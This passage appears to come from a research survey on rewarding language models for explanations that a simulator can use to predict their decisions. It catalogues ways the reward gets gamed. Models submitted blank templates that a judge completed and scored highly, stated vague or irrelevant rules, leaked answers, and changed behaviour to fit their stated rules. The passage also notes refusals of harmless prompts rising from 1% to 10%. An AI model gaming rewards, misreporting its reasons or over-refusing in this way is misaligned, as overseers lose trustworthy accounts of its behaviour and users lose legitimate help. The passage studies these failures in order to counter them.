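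The questions may explain more of the difference. Qwen can work out what it would answer without a hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, whereas Llama can only guess which answer Qwen would choose. Qwen's advantage is real, but it comes from being able to repeat a calculation and doesn't require Qwen to know why it answered as it did. The same shortcut could produce much of Guo and colleagues' coupling, since their models also had to state the answer they would give without the cue. It helps much less with CHIVE's questions, where the model would have to imagine many long replies to an edited prompt and estimate how often an odd behaviour would appear in them.

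Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped simulators slightly more than explanations from other models. Most of the models they tested reason privately before answering, so they may have gained the advantage by rereading that reasoning. The Gemma models, which don't reason privately, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 percentage points of NSG. The outsiders in that experiment had also seen only one answer from the model they were explaining, while those in the other two studies had learned from thousands of examples, which makes them much harder to beat.

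Evidence from a simpler task is also negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a study in which Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models.

These results support a limited form of privileged access. Models have an advantage in predicting answers that they can work out again, and perhaps a small advantage in describing the criteria they apply. Nobody has shown that they have an advantage in identifying the causes of unusual behaviour, which is where users most need an explanation. Rewarding prediction can still improve explanations without privileged access, because a model can learn about itself from examples. But in that case the bank could train a separate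 model on the loan model's decisions and expect equally good explanations from it.

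## How a reward for prediction can be gamed

A bank that rewards its loan model whenever a simulator correctly predicts the model's decisions hopes to get explanation C, which gives the income rule and lists the postcodes. By Goodhart's law, the bank may get something else, because several other things also raise the score.

| How the score rises without a better explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
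| The simulator works out the answer by itself | Seen in tests of finished explanations, not as a result of training |
| The explanation gives the answer away | Seen in finished explanations, and a similar trick appeared in training on another task |
| The explanation is too vague to be wrong | Appeared in training |
| The model's behaviour changes to fit the explanation | Researchers produced it on purpose |
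| The tests leave out a factor that matters | Happened in training |
| The predictions are right but the stated cause is wrong | Mostly an argument, with some indirect evidence |

### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of small text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. A language model, acting as the simulator, read a description of the task, examples of the classifier's decisions and some explanations, then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts.

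The classifier was wrong about half of the new texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several collections of texts. They must therefore have given the classifier's wrong answer on at least 40% of the texts it misclassified (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled both. Explanations added only a little for three of the four simulators, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't show this pattern.

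The content of the explanations hardly mattered either. One method's explanation listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence that someone was a dentist, while another's listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. The average score on those biographies was 71.2% with each method.

NSG subtracts the simulator's accuracy without an explanation, so the simulator's own skill doesn't count in the explanation's favour. But if the simulator makes the same prediction whichever explanation it reads, explanations A and C get the same reward, and training won't favour either. The loan model could also raise its NSG by writing a good short lesson on credit risk, which would help a simulator predict any sensible lender. Since borrowed explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, a developer would do better to subtract the simulator's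 accuracy with a borrowed explanation than its accuracy with none.

Instructions to the simulator are an unreliable remedy. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* warns the simulator not to assume that the model is right, but when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their simulators to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell. They recommend testing mainly on the classifier's errors and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve. Explanations helped most with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. They also recommend using several simulators. The CHIVE results support this, since the same explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones.

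None of these simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering. Stronger simulators may follow explanations more carefully, but they can also solve more tasks without the explanations.

### Explanations that give the answer away

One way to make a simulator rely on the explanation is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". Poché and colleagues showed how this fails by inventing an explanation that consists only of the name of the class the classifier chose. This explanation is empty when the names are visible, because it attributes the answer "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon". But when the names are hidden, the simulator can use it to work out that Class_0 means surgeon, and then classify the texts by itself. The explanation outperformed every real method the researchers compared it with. Banning class names from explanations wouldn't solve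 the problem, since a phrase like "performs operations" would also identify the class.

The trick is even simpler when the simulator has to predict the very decision that the explanation is about, because the explanation often states it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They didn't want to discard every explanation that leaks, because explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one collection of questions and 97% on another. They instead counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. They then calculated the gain in accuracy separately for the two groups and averaged the results:

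LAS = ½ × [ (W₁ − N₁) + (W₀ − N₀) ]

LAS is the leakage-adjusted simulatability score. W is the simulator's accuracy when it sees the question and the explanation, and N is its accuracy when it sees only the question. The subscript 1 marks the leaking explanations, and 0 marks the rest.

| Explanations | Number | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 56 | 30 points |
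| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 14 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 92 | 70 | 22 points |

The plain gain is 22 points, but the LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points, because the explanations that didn't reveal the answer made the simulator less accurate.

The adjustment reversed the ranking of model and human explanations on a set of common-sense questions. One model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people, but the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 and the human ones had 14.7. Readers' ratings would not have exposed the problem, since the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away. The adjustment is only partial, because leaking explanations still supply half of the score, and some or all of their gain comes from the leak.

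Hase and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for leakage. The reward was

α × P(answer | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation alone)

where α sets the balance between helping the simulator and not leaking. In one case leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But LAS improved by a statistically significant amount in only one of the four cases trained with the more stable method, so the penalty reduced the trick without clearly producing better explanations. It also punishes honest explanations that happen to state their conclusion. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might respond better.

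Asking about a changed input removes the simplest kind of leakage, because the original decision is no longer the answer. A model that can predict what the tests will be like could still add to its explanation, "I would also refuse her at £40,000, or if she moved to the next street." A few statements like this make an explanation more useful, but a hundred of them would be a table of decisions with no rule. The developer can limit this by restricting the explanation's length and choosing the tests after the model has written it.

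*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a more blatant example of gaming that appeared in training. A model was learning to propose research ideas, and a judge model compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The first model learned to submit a blank template containing phrases like "your detailed explanation here". The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the data and was close to its maximum of 1 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered this by reading the highest-scoring outputs, and changed the judge. A simulator with access to the model's real decision could similarly fill in what an explanation leaves out, so the developer should hide that decision from the simulator.

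### Explanations too vague to be wrong

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its descriptions of its behaviour agree with the behaviour. The model receives two prompts separately. One asks how it handles a kind of request, such as requests that could invoke discrimination, and the other is an actual request of that kind. It writes each answer without seeing the other. A consistency function φ then scores the pair, and training tries to maximize

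the average of φ(stated rule, response)

The score can rise because the rule changes or because the response does. Explanation training adjusts only the rules, behaviour training adjusts only the responses, and mixed training adjusts both.

The researchers first tried explanation training where the model could not be vague. The model had learned to produce flips of 100 named coins with different biases, and it had to state each coin's probability of heads. For φ they used the logarithmic score of the stated probability on the model's own flips. If a coin comes up heads 80% of the time, stating 0.8 earns an average of about −0.50 per flip, while a noncommittal 0.5 earns −0.69. On coins left out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. (R² is 1 if every stated bias is exactly right, and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average bias for every coin.)

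Rules in ordinary language were harder to score. Models often ended up claiming to follow "be safe" in every situation. The claim might be true by the model's own idea of safety, but a reader can't use it to predict which requests the model will refuse. Explanation A of the loan model is hard to prove wrong for the same reason, since any decision is compatible with weighing the whole financial picture.

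The scoring method made this easier. Pres and colleagues used copies of the model as jurors, which judged whether the response complied with the rule. A rule that permits nearly everything is almost impossible to break, so it can pass this test without predicting anything. The researchers had first asked the jurors how likely each response was under the rule, which would have penalized vague rules as the coin score did. But the jurors' probabilities varied too little to be useful, and it was hard to make the jurors apply the rule instead of their own assessment of the response. The researchers consider asking only about compliance their biggest limitation.

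They added several safeguards. The prompt required the model to state what it would and would not write, and under what conditions. They merged overlapping principles into ten distinct categories, so that one slogan could not cover them all. They also instructed four of the eight jurors to each favour a particular moral theory, and the other four to each reject one. Jurors with such different views should disagree about a vague rule, which lowers its average score.

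With these safeguards, explanation training raised NSG from −0.09 to 0.81 on 400 borderline requests. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether the trained model would refuse each request. Given its accuracy without explanations, this implies that its accuracy with them rose from about 71% to about 95%. Refusing or complying is simple behaviour, but the gain is still far larger than any Mayne and colleagues measured in untrained explanations.

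However, the new rules were odd. One user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". Before training, the model claimed that it would not promote discrimination, then offered to help. After explanation training it still helped, but its rule for such requests now prohibited suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. All eight jurors found the response consistent with this rule, although their instructions were to reject rules unrelated to the request. The rule does predict behaviour, because a predictor can work out that the model will do almost anything not on the list. But a person who wanted to know how the model handles discrimination would have to notice that the list doesn't mention it.

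A model can also avoid being wrong by mentioning everything. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. When the researchers also penalized irrelevant points, the model eventually began repeating the same critique. A loan model could similarly name every entry on the application form. Cheah and colleagues' reward discourages this by penalizing an explanation for mentioning a factor that made no difference.

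### Behaviour changed to fit the explanation

Behaviour training had nearly the opposite effect. The model went from complying with 15% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard set, to complying with 0.5%, while NSG fell to −0.29. Mixed training was in between, with 3.5% compliance and an NSG of 0.66.

Pres and colleagues attribute the low NSG partly to the model becoming more like other well-behaved models. The predictor was right 78.5% of the time without explanations, up from 73.0%, which left less for explanations to add. But a better baseline can only reduce the gain to zero, not make it negative. An NSG of −0.29 implies that accuracy fell to about 72% when the predictor read the rules, so the rules were misleading it. The researchers also suggest that the model may not have followed its rules on new requests.

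There is a good case for calling this alignment. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish self-description, which changes what a model says about itself, from self-alignment, which changes what it does to match what it says. They expect each to help the other, since a better-aligned model should be easier to describe. Suppose the loan model gives explanation B, and training then stops it from refusing people because of their postcodes. The bank now has a fairer model and a true explanation. Organizations do much the same when they publish a policy and then hold their staff to it.

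This is arguably gaming because the bank asked for an explanation to find out how the model had been deciding. After the change, B gets a perfect score, but nobody learns why the model refused people last year. The reward also favours behaviour that is easy to describe, even if it is bad. For example, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues rewarded the model for engaging with requests and continued its ordinary training, but refusals of harmless prompts still rose from 1% to 10%. They accept that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. The position paper also cites Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can make sycophancy worse in models built for studying it.

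It is unclear whether the stated rule contributed much. In a comparison run, the reward depended only on whether the model would endorse its own response, without reference to a rule. That model did slightly better than the behaviour-trained one on a test of whether it refused and complied as its rules implied.

Whether a model is gaming the score when it changes its behaviour to fit the rule in its explanation depends on what the developer wanted to measure. If people have checked the rule and want the model to follow it, the change is the aim. If the score is supposed to show how well the model reports what it already does, the change is gaming. A developer with the second purpose can score explanations against decisions that a saved copy of the model made before training, and measure separately how far the behaviour has moved. Training only the explanations doesn't fully prevent the behaviour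 from changing, because the same parameters produce both. Harmful compliance fell somewhat even under explanation training, despite a penalty for changes in behaviour.

### Tests that miss what matters

Explanations B and C of the loan model earn the same reward if no test changes the postcode, and they usually still do if such tests are rare. Suppose 2% of the tests change the postcode in a way that affects the decision, and each explanation faces the same ten tests. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. When B and C tie, even a slight preference for shorter or more pleasant explanations makes B win. Training could therefore remove the postcode from the explanation even if nobody wanted to hide it.

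Pres and colleagues ran into this problem with a second model, Qwen3 8B, which complied with almost every request in the training data. The data therefore had almost no examples of what its rules should forbid, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. The jurors agreed nearly unanimously from the first step. The consistency score levelled off at about 0.8, much as it had for Llama, but the explanations became only slightly more useful for predicting behaviour on new requests. The researchers recommend adding borderline requests that produce both refusals and compliance. Mayne and colleagues similarly made sure that each set of changed inputs included cases with different correct answers.

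Who writes the tests also matters. In another evaluation of Self-CTRL, Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule was true. After explanation training, the model refused 92% of the requests it should have refused, up from 36%. Requests written from the rule are a good test of what it contains but are unlikely to reveal what it omits. A tester who had read only B would invent applicants earning just under and just over £20,000, but would have no reason to think of postcodes. Some of the tests should therefore come from people or programs that haven't seen the explanation, such as the CHIVE investigator that searches for unexpected behaviour.

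Even well-chosen tests measure average accuracy. A factor that decides one application in a thousand can change the simulator's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on a random sample, however much it matters to the people affected. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG can't give the worst-case guarantees that some safety uses need. Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviour, and they did not test it on inputs designed to make the explanations fail.

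### Right predictions from the wrong cause

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to all tests that compare a model's explanations with its outputs. They argue that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether the outputs agree with one another, and that this is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes, which might not even share parameters. A deceptive model could also hide what drives its answers by giving explanations consistent with them.

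They supported the argument by running eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, and the results disagreed widely. On one task, between 1% and 65% of a small Llama 2 model's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a very weak model, passed some tests every time and others never, because inserted text had almost no effect on its answers. These results are good evidence that the tests don't all measure the same thing, but weaker evidence that none of them measures faithfulness, since an explanation might be faithful in one respect and not in another.

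They also tried their own new measure, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. The score would be low if the postcode contributed most to a refusal but the applicant's savings contributed most to the explanation. They regard this measure as closer to the model's workings, but still as a measure of self-consistency.

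Later work shows that a model's written reasoning can agree with its answer without influencing it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model may take a shortcut from the question to an answer that happens to agree with the steps it wrote down. The test is to change one of the steps, for example by reversing the answer to a sub-question, and see whether the final answer changes accordingly. In *RFEval* (2026), two strong models were consistent in 99% and 93% of their original outputs, but scored lower when researchers gave them reasoning that supported a different conclusion and checked whether their answers followed it. These experiments show only that the gap Parcalabescu and Frank describe is possible, because they concern reasoning written before the answer and neither model had been trained on a reward for prediction.

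One reply is that a test on changed inputs does more than compare statements. If inserting a phrase changes the decision, as in the experiments by Cheah and colleagues, the phrase was a cause, whatever happened inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test, not as an account of the internal computation. Most of the objection no longer applies under this definition, which is also enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

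Accurate prediction in tested cases isn't enough for someone who needs to know what the model would do in circumstances that nobody can test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model's ability to predict its own behaviour does not settle which of two mechanisms produces its explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related criticism of the reconstruction score used to train those autoencoders. Replacing the activation's true purpose in the text with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt activation. Changing the activation and watching what the model does would expose the false account, because only the true one predicts the result.

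The other reply is that the two kinds of faithfulness may improve together in practice, even though one could improve without the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training models on tests of inputs and outputs also improved faithfulness to what the models' parameters contain in 40 of 48 combinations of model, test, training method and data. The size of the improvement varied widely, and training directly on the internal measure carried over to the other tests more consistently. This is the most direct evidence against the pessimistic reading of the objection, but with eight failures in 48, a developer can't assume that the internal improvement will follow.

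Making the reward depend on an intervention doesn't guarantee success either. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward based on how much a model's decisions changed when researchers altered its written reasoning. Faithfulness didn't measurably improve, and repeated runs with the same reward differed more than runs with different rewards. This may be because the model could earn the reward by relying on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. To rule that out, a developer has to compare the effect of changing the reasoning with the effect of replacing it with meaningless filler.
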